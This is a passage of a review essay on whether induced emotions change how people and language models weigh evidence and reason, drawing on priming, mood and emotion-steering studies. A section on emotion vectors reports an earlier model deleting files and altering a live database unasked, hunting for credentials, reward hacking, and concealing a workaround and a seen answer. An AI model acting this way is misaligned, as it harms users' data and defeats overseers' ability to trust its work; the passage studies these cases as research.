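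Readers' estimates for every cause of death were about 40 per cent higher than the control group's, whatever the story was about. If the stories worked by association, a story about leukaemia should have raised estimates most for leukaemia, somewhat less for lung and stomach cancer, and hardly at all for tornadoes. In a third study, estimates of bankruptcy and divorce rose too. A depressing story that mentioned neither death nor risk had almost the same effect as the others.

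Reading a story about leukaemia raised people's estimates of other risks as much as their estimates of cancer risk. Schwarz and Clore consider this incompatible with the idea that moods work by bringing matching material to mind. They think readers judged the risks partly by how they felt, which would raise every estimate alike. A defender of Bower's theory could reply that activating the sadness unit should also raise every estimate, because the unit is linked to every kind of misfortune. But the story should also activate ideas about cancer directly, which should have raised the cancer estimates further than the rest. Critics also point out that a unit linked to so many memories would pass very little activation to each.

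The experiment is therefore good evidence that the stories did more than prime their own topics, but it is not evidence of a change in processing style. A reader who would normally estimate 1,000 deaths from one cause and 100 from another would estimate 1,400 and 140 after a sad story. The ratio is still ten to one, so the interaction b3 is 0 on a logarithmic scale, and the reader distinguishes common causes from rare ones as well as before.

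### Priming a way of working

The main objection to the argument concerns premise 2. "Careful", "check", "compare" and "doubt" are concepts like any other, so a prime that makes one of them easier to use may change how people do the next task, not only what they think about while doing it. Psychologists call a way of working that carries over from one task to another a mindset.

Gollwitzer, Heckhausen and Steller (1990), in *Deliberative and Implemental Mind-Sets*, tested this with 97 male students in Bochum. Some weighed the pros and cons of an unresolved personal decision, such as whether to move out of their parents' home. Others planned when, where and how to carry out something they had already decided to do. A control group looked at nature photographs for about half an hour. In what they took for a separate test of creativity, all of them then continued three fairy tales. In one, a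 king has to go to war and has nobody to look after his daughter. Raters who did not know which group a student belonged to counted how often the characters weighed up a choice and how often they got on with carrying one out:

| Earlier task | Weighing up a choice | Carrying one out |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberating | 1.00 | 5.81 |
| Looking at photographs | 0.71 | 6.94 |
| Planning | 0.38 | 7.85 |

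The earlier task influenced the stories the students wrote, although the differences were small. The two tasks used different typefaces and paper to hide the link between them, and no student reported suspecting one. But the experiment is weaker evidence against premise 2 than it first appears. Students who had been deliberating tended to write about characters who deliberate, so the priming affected the content of their stories. The experiment did not measure whether the students themselves weighed evidence differently.

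*How One Thing Leads to Another* (Xu and Schwarz, 2017) reviews experiments by Alison Jing Xu and Robert Wyer in which people first listed their thoughts about statements they were likely to agree with, or statements they were likely to reject. This gave the first group practice in supporting claims and the second group practice in arguing against them. People who had practised arguing against claims then rated an attractive holiday spot lower than people who had practised supporting them, whose ratings matched those of a control group. With off-putting dishes such as scorpion, practice in supporting raised the ratings and practice in arguing made no difference.

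Both kinds of practice narrowed the gap between appealing and unappealing things, which is a negative b3 without any induced emotion. The evidence has weaknesses, because holidays and scorpions differ in more than their appeal, and ratings already near one end of a scale have little room to move further. Some of the statements, such as one in favour of higher tuition fees, may also have annoyed the students. But a change in accuracy is harder to explain in these ways. People who describe a face in words become worse at recognising it later, and Xu and Schwarz report an experiment in which describing one face also made people worse at recognising a different face. The habit of using words seems to have carried over to a task that needs visual memory.

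Priming a habit can also make people spend longer on a task. In *Mental Modes*, musicians exposed to cues related to music spent more time rehearsing nonsense words than musicians who were not. *Mental Modes* suggests that music puts musicians in the frame of mind for deliberate practice. If the cue had been a sad tune, an experimenter might have attributed the extra time to sadness.

Not every priming effect is reliable. *Priming Effects on Behavior and Priming Behavioral Concepts* (Albarracin and Dai, 2022) describes a heated dispute over failures to replicate small studies from the 2000s. Critics have used these failures to argue that priming does not affect behaviour at all. The mindset experiments differ from many of the disputed studies because people practised a procedure for some time, whereas a typical prime is a word or an image. Gollwitzer and colleagues think a procedure carries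 over only if people practise it intensively and then have a second task in which they can use it.

Premise 2 is therefore too strong, because priming a procedure can change sensitivity to evidence, even though priming a topic should not. Reading a sad story gives people no practice in weighing arguments, so the priming objection works for them only if sadness and carefulness are linked strongly enough that activating one activates the other. A language model may have such a link without any practice, because it has read many descriptions of worried people checking things twice.

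According to Xu and Schwarz, the influence of a mindset fades with time, but probably more slowly than that of a primed concept. A lasting change in how someone works is therefore not by itself a sign of a mood.

A state can also act through priming. In another study that Xu and Schwarz describe, hungry people took 70 per cent more binder clips for their own use than people who had just eaten, although they liked the clips no better. Hunger, a real state, seems to have primed a general procedure for getting things. A real mood might likewise affect thinking by making a careful procedure easier to use, as feelings-as-information theory proposes. Evidence that an effect works through priming is therefore not evidence against an affective state causing it.

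### Whether emotion changes evidence sensitivity

Premise 3 is well supported in people, notably by the experiments on student fees. An experiment by Storbeck and Clore adds a result that is very hard to attribute to sad ideas. Students listened to 12 minutes of Mozart, to make them happy, or of a slow piece by Mahler, to make them sad, and then did one of three priming tasks. In one task, they decided whether strings of letters were words. Happy students were 30 milliseconds faster when a related word had come first than when an unrelated one had (676 versus 706 milliseconds). For sad students, the difference was 11 milliseconds (753 versus 764), which was not statistically significant. The other two tasks gave the same pattern, and students in their ordinary mood showed priming much as the happy ones did.

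If sadness acted only as a prime, it might speed up responses to sad words, but it should not stop "nurse" from speeding up responses to "doctor". Sadness seems to have altered how activation spreads in general, and the music contained no sad text that could have primed anything. However, the differences between the moods were only just significant (p between 0.03 and 0.04), and Storbeck and Clore excluded 23 of 223 students because their mood had not changed as intended, so the remaining groups were no longer strictly random. Other laboratories have found similar effects. *How Emotion Relates to Language and Cognition* describes a study by Lemonnier and Alexopoulos in which priming between words of the same emotional tone also disappeared when music or facial posture induced negative affect.

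Mood effects can disappear when people attribute their mood to an irrelevant source, which supports a role for mood but does not separate it from a prime. In telephone interviews, people reported higher satisfaction with life on sunny days than on rainy ones, but not if the interviewer had casually mentioned the weather first. This concerns the content of a judgment, but Schwarz and Clore cite later experiments by Sinclair, Mark and Clore and by Gasper in which differences in processing style also disappeared once people had reason to distrust their mood. Schwarz and Clore apply the same reasoning to primed thoughts, which people discount, and often overcorrect for, when they notice where the thoughts came from.

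In language models, premise 3 is much less certain. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, using a card game that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty. A player draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money in the long run because of heavy penalties, while the other two pay $50 a card and come out ahead. Before the game, the model wrote a short scene meant to evoke an emotion without naming it, and the researchers placed the scene in the conversation as the model's own statement.

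Emotion made no significant difference to the models' choices on average. In some combinations of model and set-up, however, anger made the model less sensitive to penalties, which is a change in evidence sensitivity. But Ho and colleagues compared models given an angry scene with models that played the game without any scene, so the design can't rule out that a pleasant or neutral scene would have had the same effect.

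### Acting out a known effect

A participant who guesses the hypothesis may act it out, so experimenters hide the link between the mood and the task. A language model could act it out without guessing, because its training data include novels, diaries and advice columns about how sad, angry and frightened people behave. The data probably also include the psychology papers, so the model may have learned the published result.

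Some models write that they are acting out an emotion. Tak and colleagues describe a model that works out that a gamble is worth more than a sure payment, then writes that "since the user wants me to show fear, I will avoid gambles". They call this "thinking about emotion", as opposed to the "emotional thinking" that steering produced. A steered model has no request to show fear, but it may still write in a frightened tone because it has learned how frightened people write.

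*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes a related point about emotion vectors. Human text contains a rich structure of relations between fear, anger, joy and shame, and a model that learns to predict this text may learn that structure without having emotions of its own. The model may also represent fear while attributing it to a character, the user or the persona it is writing as. According to the article, evidence that an emotion belongs to the system itself would have to track the system's own history, such as repeated failures at a task, and go beyond what human emotion concepts explain.

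"Imitation" may not be quite the right word, however. The same article cites Boisseau's argument that a language model does not strictly imitate anyone, because imitating requires a behaviour of one's own to depart from. If so, the useful question is how the sad story changes the answer. The model may reason from a description of sad people, or the story may directly change how the model handles evidence.

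### Two models that slow down

Suppose two models each solve a neutral logic puzzle, writing 400 tokens of reasoning after a story about a garden and 600 after a story about a bereavement. Model A has learned that sad people are slow and careful, and it treats the sad story as a cue to write as a bereaved person would. In model B, sad text raises an internal setting that controls how much the model checks its work before answering, regardless of what it has learned about sad people.

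The number of tokens doesn't distinguish A from B, and accuracy may not either. If A acts out carefulness by checking each step, it will catch more mistakes, just as B does. Asking the models doesn't help. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers injected states such as pain and fear into small models, then asked the models what had happened to them, once with the state still present and once with only the text. The answers matched in 98.7 to 100 per cent of trials, so the models' reports depended almost entirely on what they could read. In one modest exception, under one wording of the question, Llama detected a change in 8 of 120 trials with fear or another emotion present that it missed from the text alone.

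Other observations would be more useful:

| Observation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| After reading a convincing but false article saying that sad people rush | Reasons more briefly | Still reasons for longer |
| On a task where the model has not learned how sad people behave | No consistent change | The same change |
| When asked to write as a cheerful person | The effect disappears | The effect may weaken but remains |
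| When told that the story appeared by mistake | The effect disappears | Unclear |

The false article is probably the best test, because it separates the effect of what the model has learned about sad people from the direct effect of sad text. Researchers would need a control in which the model reads the article without the sad story, since an article about rushing could itself prime rushing. The last row is unclear because people also stop relying on a mood when they learn that it has nothing to do with the task, so a model that behaved like them would lose the effect even if it had not been role-playing.

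An imitation could be so thorough that none of these tests would detect it. Model A would then slow down on every task, including unfamiliar ones, no matter what it read about sad people. It would have the same changed setting as model B, and calling the slowdown an imitation would no longer explain anything about the model's behaviour.

Goldenberg and Gross would accept a result like model B's as relevant evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), they argue that an emotion reorganises processing, as when fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions, but that the emotion vectors in Claude only alter what the model produces. They would want to see lasting changes in attention, speed and type of response that affect several systems at once.

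But they also state that no such reorganisation happens in Claude, partly because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. A fixed structure doesn't rule out reorganisation, because how much weight a model gives to each earlier word depends on its activations, which an emotion vector changes. The experiments by Sofroniew and colleagues don't show whether this makes the model weigh evidence more or less carefully.

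### Controls for a language-model experiment

Each rival explanation needs a control, and each control should be compared on b3, the change in evidence sensitivity. The simplest control, which the card-game experiment lacked, is neutral text of the same length as the emotional text. It shows whether any additional text would have had the same effect. The neutral text should resemble the emotional text in other ways too. A story about a bereavement has a main character and a plot, so a story about someone repainting a fence is a better match than an encyclopedia entry.

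Researchers can use a list of emotional words to test whether emotional vocabulary alone changes how a task is done. They can make the list by shuffling the words of the sad story, which keeps the length and vocabulary but removes the event. If the shuffled version changes evidence sensitivity as much as the story does, the effect doesn't depend on the sad event. In people, emotional words can have different effects from other emotional material of the same valence.

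Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018), in *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, flashed pleasant or unpleasant faces and words at students during a sorting task, then let them pour themselves a new soft drink. Students drank more after pleasant faces than after unpleasant ones, while the words tended to have the opposite effect. One possible explanation is that pictures produce bodily reactions more readily than words do.

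The third control concerns the concept of care. A prompt such as "check every step", with no emotion in it, shows how much evidence sensitivity changes when only the procedure is primed. If a sad story has no more effect than this prompt, priming a procedure could explain the whole result. Steering allows a finer version. Let s be the vector for sadness and c a vector for caution. Researchers can remove from s whatever it shares with c:

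s′ = s − (s·c / c·c) c

Here s·c is the dot product, which measures how far the two vectors point in the same direction, and s′ is at right angles to c. If steering with s′ still changes evidence sensitivity, the part of sadness that resembles caution isn't the cause. If the effect disappears, the link from sadness to caution probably caused it. That result would fit semantic priming, but also a real mood that acts through a careful procedure. A single vector may also miss some of what a model represents about caution.

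Comparing two emotions of the same valence, such as anger and worry, tests whether the effect comes from a general shift towards the unpleasant. Experimenters must confirm that the model distinguishes the two. Ho and colleagues asked six models to imagine scenes and rate them for valence and arousal, and in two of the models, Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4 Mini, the ratings for anger and sadness overlapped. Even a clear difference between anger and worry would do little to rule out imitation, because most people expect angry people to be rash and worried people to be careful.

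The strictest control therefore uses effects that lay people do not predict. Few people would guess that sadness stops one word from speeding up responses to a related word, or that people who become happy after hearing arguments are more sensitive to the quality of those arguments. Researchers could ask a panel of lay people to predict the effects and keep only those the panel gets wrong. A language model may still have been trained on the papers that report these effects, so researchers should also ask the same model, without any emotional text or steering, how a sad person would do the task. If its prediction matches the induced change, acting is still enough to explain that change.

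If the model shows a human-like effect that it failed to predict, it is much less likely to be deliberately acting. It could still have picked up the pattern from text written by sad people without being able to describe it. The strongest evidence would come from an effect that no study had measured in people, as long as researchers tested the model first and people afterwards.

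## Reasoning depth in language models

An induced emotion could change how much a language model reasons, or how well. Researchers can measure how much it reasons by checking whether it writes out its thinking before it answers or acts, and how long that writing is. They can judge how well it reasons by checking whether its answers are correct and follow the evidence.

### Emotional sentences before a question

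The simplest way to try to induce an emotion is to add one sentence to the prompt. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 six standard tests, with and without a short emotional sentence before each question. The tests covered arithmetic, medicine, reading, common sense, social situations and a mixture of harder reasoning tasks. GPT-4o wrote the emotional sentences, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" for fear.

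Accuracy barely changed in most cases. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest score across the six emotions.

| Model | No emotional sentence | Emotional sentence first | Question reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0 | 94.6–95.4 | 88.4–93.5 |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7 | 92.9–94.9 | 87.0–92.2 |
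| Llama 3.3 | 95.0 | 94.6–95.1 | 87.2–93.3 |
| Qwen3 | 93.9 | 93.7–94.2 | 86.7–92.7 |

The largest drop in accuracy from an emotional sentence was 1.8 percentage points, for GPT-OSS with anger. The worst rewording of the question lowered every model's accuracy by more than that. The models could not improve much on 95 per cent, but they could have got much worse, so the emotional sentences did not make them careless. Accuracy does not measure the amount of reasoning, however, because a model could think for twice as long and reach the same answer.

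Stronger wording made little difference. On medical questions, "I am extremely afraid" had much the same effect as "I am afraid". On 219 of those questions, emotional sentences written by four graduate students gave similar results to those written by GPT-4o. Emotional wording had the largest effect on questions about social situations, but the same emotion could help one model and hurt another.

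The sentences express the user's feelings about the assistant's work on the question, so the affect is related to the task and not incidental. A model that reads about a user's fear may represent the fear as the user's without entering a similar state, just as a person can see a colleague panic without panicking. The small effects are therefore weak evidence about what a change in the model's own state would do.

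Zhao and colleagues then trained a small network to choose an emotion for each question, using records of which emotions had led to correct answers in training. On five tests it did at least as well as using the same emotion for every question did on average, and often better. They conclude that emotional wording has a weak effect that depends on the question. But they compared the emotional sentences with no added sentence. A neutral remark might also change some answers when the model is nearly undecided, and a network choosing among six neutral remarks might do equally well.

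### Reasoning about an emotion and emotional reasoning

Tak and colleagues compared prompting with steering. Their prompts told a model to pretend to be a human feeling an emotion, and listed things such a person might think. For steering, they derived vectors from texts labelled by emotion and added them at two layers. Their main model was Qwen3-4B, and they also tested Qwen3-8B and models from the Llama and Olmo families.

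The prompted models reasoned about the emotion, while the steered models wrote in an emotional tone. One moral question offered a choice between saving one life for certain and an option with a 25 per cent chance of saving five lives and a 75 per cent chance of saving three. Qwen3-4B, prompted to act afraid, correctly calculated that the second option would save 3.5 lives on average. It then chose to save one life, reasoning that a frightened person would avoid uncertainty, even though the uncertain option would save at least three. Measuring the length of its reasoning or checking its arithmetic would not have detected this error.

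Prompting and steering differed in a similar way for anger. When asked whether it preferred $20 or $30, Qwen3-8B under an anger prompt reasoned that an angry person might be too upset to care, and answered "Indifferent". Under anger steering, it sounded angrier, wondering whether the question was a trick or an attempt to make it yell, but gave the more sensible answer of $30.

These are single examples, and the written reasoning does not always match the answer. Without any emotional manipulation, the same model decided at the end of its reasoning on the $20 question to respond "Indifferent", but then chose option B, the $30.

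Tak and colleagues also checked whether the models' choices were consistent. For example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Thinking mode made choices more consistent. Emotional prompts and steering made them slightly less consistent, and stronger manipulations had a larger effect. This is a modest loss of reasoning quality, but the scores are averaged over anger, joy, sadness and fear, so we can't tell whether unpleasant emotions have a different effect from pleasant ones. The study also didn't steer with a random vector for comparison, and any disturbance to a model's activations might make its choices less consistent.

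### The missing stereotype effect

In people, anger has increased reliance on stereotypes, but sadness has not. Tak and colleagues tested this in models and found no reliable effect of either emotion, whether they used prompts or steering. In one case, a professor accuses a student of adding a section to an exam after getting it back. Two facts support the professor, two support the student, and the description mentions that the student is on academic probation for missing deadlines. The model rated from 1 to 5 how strongly it agreed that the student had cheated, and the researchers scored how closely the rating followed the probation cue.

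Tak and colleagues found little sign that anger and sadness had different effects, and suggest this is because thinking mode held the depth of processing constant. That is unlikely to be the main reason, since they found the same pattern when they ran the test on Llama models and on Qwen3 with thinking mode off. Thinking mode also does not fix the amount of reasoning, because the model can write a paragraph or several pages under the same setting.

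Another test casts doubt on the idea that written reasoning amounts to careful processing. In a study of people, those who enjoy thinking hard were more persuaded by a policy appeal whose emotional tone matched their mood. For example, an appeal might present a rise in sales tax as preventing hardship among the elderly or as preventing fraud. People who enjoy thinking less supported the policies more when they were sad, regardless of the appeal's tone. Qwen3 in thinking mode behaved like the people who enjoy thinking less.

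Tak and colleagues offer another explanation for the missing stereotype effect, that safety training has taught models not to rely on such cues. If an unsteered model gives the cue almost no weight, sadness can hardly reduce it, and anger would have to undo the training to increase it. An experimenter would first need to show that the cue affects the unsteered model's ratings.

The manipulation also may not have produced anger in the relevant sense. Anger makes people recommend less welfare support, but the manipulation often made the models recommend more, and Tak and colleagues suspect that their anger vector mixes anger with moral outrage. The emotion, the cue or the model could therefore explain the missing effect, so it is weak evidence that emotion leaves models' processing style unchanged.

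### Valence, arousal and dominance

Named emotions differ from one another in several ways at once, so Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to vary valence, arousal and dominance separately in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*. Dominance is how much in control a person feels, which is high in anger and low in fear. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They gave Qwen3-8B the same task with different emotional labels, found the features whose activity changed most, and steered the model with those features at strengths from strongly negative to strongly positive.

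Sun and colleagues measured reasoning activity partly by answer validity, or how often the model produced a machine-readable answer within a length limit. Positive valence led to 33.1 per cent more valid answers than negative valence on logic, coding and mathematics, which they interpret as more active reasoning.

Answer validity is a poor measure of reasoning depth, because the same change in validity can have opposite causes. A model may score badly because it reasons until it hits the length limit, or score well because it gives up early and guesses. Sun and colleagues attribute high validity at extreme levels of arousal to the model ending its reasoning too soon, and low validity at the extremes in story-writing to longer reasoning. In the safety tests, validity fell under high dominance because the model gave stock refusals.

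Accuracy was highest at moderate settings and fell at the extremes. Sun and colleagues found that raising valence from neutral to mildly positive increased accuracy on logic questions from 57.5 to 60.7 per cent, a relative gain of 5.6 per cent. They found a similar small gain with a second model, gpt-oss-20B. However, each gain compares the best of several settings with the neutral one, and the best of several noisy scores will usually beat a single score by chance.

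One agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps, had separate parts for making plans, judging plans and answers, and carrying out the plans. Mildly negative valence produced 33.2 per cent more workable plans than neutral valence, and positive dominance produced 79.8 per cent more workable plans than negative dominance. Negative valence also made the agent reject its plans and start again more often, which looks like closer scrutiny.

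Rejecting more plans is a sign of closer scrutiny only if the extra rejected plans are mostly bad. Otherwise the agent has just become more negative. A better measure of whether the agent used evidence is how often it chose the answer that the executing part was most confident in. The agent did this most often at mildly positive valence, arousal and dominance, and on average 42.4 per cent more often at positive settings than at negative ones. This is the opposite of what the valence rule predicts, though the executing part's preferred answer was not necessarily correct.

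Negative valence made stories 23.3 per cent more concise than positive valence did, as rated by a language model. So an unpleasant state does not always make a model write more.

As a control, Sun and colleagues also steered with randomly chosen features on the logic questions. As valence varied, the range in accuracy was 34.1 per cent of its average with the original features and 3.4 per cent with random ones, so the effects did not come merely from disturbing the network. This control does not distinguish an emotional state from a primed concept, because they found the features by changing an emotional label in the prompt. The large range also includes the fall in accuracy at the extremes, so it is better evidence that strong steering reduces accuracy than that mild steering improves it.

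### Longer reasoning and larger shifts

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, found that thinking mode usually made models' decisions more vulnerable to an irrelevant emotion, whereas it should protect them if it makes models more careful. They tested 23 small models, with up to about 4 billion parameters, on games of cooperation, bargaining and bidding, set in scenes from the strategy games Diplomacy and StarCraft II and in everyday jobs. They derived steering vectors for six emotions from descriptions of events that had made people feel them.

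For each decision, they measured how far steering moved the model from its neutral choice:

drift = average of |y_e − y_0| / R

Here y_e is the choice under the emotion, y_0 is the neutral choice and R is the range of possible choices. A model that raises its offer from $4 to $6, when offers can range from $0 to $10, has a drift of 0.2. Eighteen of the 23 models drifted more when a prompt told them to reason step by step before deciding. In Qwen3's thinking mode, drift and the number of emotional words both increased with the length of the reasoning. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early bias builds up as the model continues to reason.

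But the models drifted just as much when Lin and colleagues steered them with a random vector. The table gives average drift for five of the models:

| Model | Emotion, with reasoning | Emotion, without | Random vector, with reasoning | Random vector, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.283 | 0.227 | 0.291 | 0.238 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.297 | 0.203 | 0.305 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.239 | 0.158 | 0.245 | 0.162 |
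| Gemma-3-4B | 0.246 | 0.228 | 0.252 | 0.231 |
| Phi-3.5-4B | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.139 | 0.225 |

With reasoning, the random vector caused slightly more drift than the emotion vectors in all 23 models. Reasoning also increased the random vector's effect in 19 of them. Reasoning therefore seems to amplify disturbances in general. One likely reason is that the models always wrote the most probable next word. If steering changes one word early, the model continues from a different text, and the two versions can diverge further over a longer chain of reasoning. The rise in emotional words is weak evidence that emotion was building, since a longer text contains more words of every kind.

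The emotion vectors pushed some models in the direction that research on people predicts, while the random vector did not. Lin and colleagues measured this with a second score, which is positive when a shift matches the human pattern and negative when it goes the other way. For Llama-3.2-3B with reasoning, the average was 0.067 for the emotion vectors and 0.004 for the random vector. For the Gemma models, it was close to zero in both cases. The part of the drift that is specific to emotion is therefore small, and absent in some models. It is also a change in what the models chose, which does not necessarily mean that they weighed the situation more or less closely.

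It is uncertain how well the vectors induced the intended emotions. Lin and colleagues steered the Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and asked them to pick the label that described their current state. The anger vector made "anger" the likeliest label at up to 29 of 88 layers, but the fear vector made "fear" the likeliest at no more than 7. A model's report is poor evidence of its state, but the fear vector's weak effect on these reports still makes it doubtful that the vector induced fear.

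### Whether an agent stops to think

The clearest evidence that emotion vectors change how much a model reasons comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers studied an earlier version of the model that sometimes took destructive actions while writing software, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete, or changing a live database when the user had only asked what was wrong with it.

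The researchers took records of real sessions, cut them off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue from there many times. It was less likely to do damage when it first wrote out its thinking, apparently because doing so drew attention to the risks. They then repeated this while steering with a large set of vectors, and three groups had reliable effects:

| Vectors | Examples | Thinking before acting | Destructive actions |
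|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant emotions | Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
| Unpleasant emotions | Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful traits | Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

Sessions without steering showed the same pattern. Pleasant emotion vectors were more active just before destructive actions than before comparable moments when the model stopped to think, while unpleasant and careful vectors were less active.

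These results resemble the effects of mood in people, in whom pleasant states lead to quick action and unpleasant ones to scrutiny. Anthropic called the emotional effects somewhat unexpected and suggested a parallel with the rumination and reduced sense of agency people experience in low moods. General disturbance could explain most of the drift in small models, but it does not explain why pleasant and unpleasant vectors had opposite effects.

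The evidence has other weaknesses. Anthropic's account describes the direction of the effects but not their size, so it gives no reason to think they are large. "Thinking" here means only that the continuation contained a block of written reasoning, whatever its length or quality. The vectors Anthropic names also confound valence with arousal, since peace and relaxation are calm while frustration and paranoia are agitated. Testing joy and gloom would help separate the two.

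The results also compare adding a vector with subtracting it, so they do not show whether peacefulness made the model reckless or removing it made the model careful. Such a comparison can also hide effects, because if adding and subtracting a vector change behaviour in the same way, the changes cancel out. In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for passwords and other credentials. Anthropic found that both adding and subtracting a vector for "unsafe and risky code" reduced this behaviour. When the vector was added, the model often flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue, whereas when it was subtracted, the model did the task by ordinary means without trying the risky method.

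Above all, the test does not vary the evidence. Every session came from a case in which the model went on to do something it should not have done, so fewer destructive actions could mean only that the model had become reluctant to do anything. Researchers could pair each session with one in which the user had clearly authorised the deletion. If frustration lowered the log-odds of deletion equally in both, it would have changed only the model's bias against deleting. If it lowered them mainly where the user had given no permission, it would have made the model more sensitive to the evidence. Forcing or preventing thinking under each vector would also show whether emotion affects destructive actions through thinking or separately.

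### Emotions or situations

The careful traits had the same effects as the unpleasant emotions, which suggests that the effects may come from a link to caution. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) develops this into a rival explanation. Paranoia is an emotional state and perfectionism is a personality trait, so it is odd for them to have the same effect if emotion is the cause. Peiris proposes that the model represents features of its situation, such as how tight the constraints are, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone, and then does what usually follows in such a situation. Emotion vectors would pick up part of this representation, because people describe situations in emotional language. On this view, both paranoia and perfectionism place the model in a situation that calls for care.

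Peiris also points to an apparent conflict in the evidence. Unpleasant emotions made Mythos Preview less destructive, but elsewhere in the card a vector for desperation became more active before reward hacking, or passing a test by a shortcut without doing the task. In one case, desperation rose as the model attempted an impossible proof, fell when it settled on a trivial trick, rose briefly when it doubted the trick, and gave way to hope and satisfaction as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris argues that satisfaction at a wrong proof makes little sense as an emotion, but would make sense if the model represents itself as handing in finished work.

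This argument is not strong. People are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong, and some hand in bad work with relief. It is also not a problem that different unpleasant emotions have different effects, since anger and worry do in people. Peiris replies that allowing each emotion its own effects makes the emotional explanation hard to disprove. The situational explanation is also hard to disprove, because a researcher can describe a suitable situation after seeing any result.

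Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding the desperation vector to Claude Sonnet 4.5 increased reward hacking while the model's writing stayed composed. Subtracting the calm vector also increased reward hacking, but the writing became agitated, with capital letters and interruptions. Peiris concludes that desperation was not the cause, because it would have shown in the writing. But a state can affect what someone does without affecting how they write, so the composed writing does not rule out desperation. The larger pattern is puzzling, because less calm led to more cheating in one model while more peace led to more destruction in another, so calm does not simply make models more or less careful.

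The two explanations may also be closer than Peiris suggests. According to the appraisal theories described earlier, an emotion consists partly of an interpretation of the situation, so a representation like the one Peiris describes could be part of an emotion. If so, the disagreement is about whether the model represents anything emotional beyond the situation.

Peiris proposes a test that uses sessions Anthropic has already analysed. In one, the model wrote code that erased the evidence of a workaround. In another, it widened a margin of error so that an answer it had accidentally seen would not look suspicious. Anthropic reported that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but did not report the activity of the emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors were flat while the concealment features were strong, they would miss something that matters for predicting the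 model's behaviour. That would show that concealment is not emotional, but not how frustration affects an agent that is about to delete a file.

To test whether frustration itself makes a model deliberate more, researchers could remove from the frustration vector whatever it shares with the vectors for "cautious", "perfectionist" and "analytical", and steer with the remainder. If the model still thought more before acting, frustration would affect deliberation independently of those traits. If the effect vanished, the ordinary association between unpleasant feelings and caution would be enough to explain why the model had thought more.

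## Exploration in people and in language models

Processing style includes how widely people search before they settle on an option. Psychologists often study this with the two-armed bandit, a game with two slot machines that pay different amounts on average. The player does not know which pays more. On each turn the player chooses one machine and sees what it pays. Exploitation means choosing the machine that has paid better so far. Exploration means choosing the other one, in case it is better than it looks. A player who never explores may stick with the worse machine, and one who explores for too long wastes turns on it.

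### Random and directed exploration

In directed exploration, a person favours an option because they know little about it. *Trait somatic anxiety is associated with reduced directed exploration* (Fan, Gershman and Phelps, 2023) gives the example of trying a new café to find out whether it is better than the usual one. In random exploration, a person who is unsure about the options chooses less consistently, without favouring the unfamiliar one.

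People's choices become more variable when they have more turns left in which to use what they learn. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used flexible neural networks to look for hidden patterns in this extra variability. The networks could not fully account for it, which suggests that much of it is truly random.

Researchers measure the two forms of exploration with a probit model:

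P = Φ(w1·V + w2·RU + w3·V/TU)

P is the probability of choosing machine 1, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. The value difference, V, is the player's estimate of machine 1's average payoff minus their estimate of machine 2's. Each estimate has an uncertainty, u1 or u2, which shrinks as the player sees more results. Relative uncertainty, RU, is u1 − u2, and total uncertainty, TU, is √(u1² + u2²).

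The weight w1 measures exploitation, which is how strongly the value difference affects choice at any level of uncertainty. The weight w2 measures directed exploration, because a positive w2 favours the machine the player knows less about. The weight w3 measures random exploration, because dividing V by TU makes the value difference count for less when the player is unsure about both machines. *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies* explains that the model combines two standard algorithms, one that adds a bonus to uncertain options and one that makes choices more variable as total uncertainty grows.

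Suppose machine 1 looks better by 2 coins, and the uncertainties are 3 coins for machine 1 and 4 for machine 2. V is 2, RU is −1 and TU is 5. With w1 = 0.3, w2 = 0.2 and w3 = 1, the sum in brackets is 0.8, and the player chooses machine 1 with probability 0.79. Without directed exploration (w2 = 0), the probability would be 0.84. If w2 were still 0.2 but the uncertainties were 20 and 21, RU would still be −1 but TU would be 29, and the probability would be 0.68.

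In this game the evidence is the machines' past payouts, and the effect of V on the sum is w1 + w3/TU, so a mood that changes w1 or w3 changes evidence sensitivity. As with τ in the logistic rule, though, a fall in w1 alone could be carelessness. Exploration should make choices more variable when the player has more turns left, which carelessness need not do.

Language models explore differently from people even without any emotional manipulation. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that models without thinking mode used more random and less directed exploration than people, and explored mostly at the start of the game. Thinking mode increased directed exploration, and some models then behaved much like people when payoffs were stable. When payoffs drifted over time, even models in thinking mode used almost no directed exploration.

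The word "random" can also be misleading for language models. A language model set to always give its most likely answer makes no random choices, but the probit model still attributes any choice that the payoffs don't explain to chance. A habit such as preferring whichever machine comes first in the prompt could therefore look like random exploration.

### Anxiety and exploration in people

Fan and colleagues ran two online experiments with 985 people in total. The players knew which machines were stable and which were fluctuating, meaning their average payoff drifted during the game. They also filled in questionnaires about how anxious they usually were.

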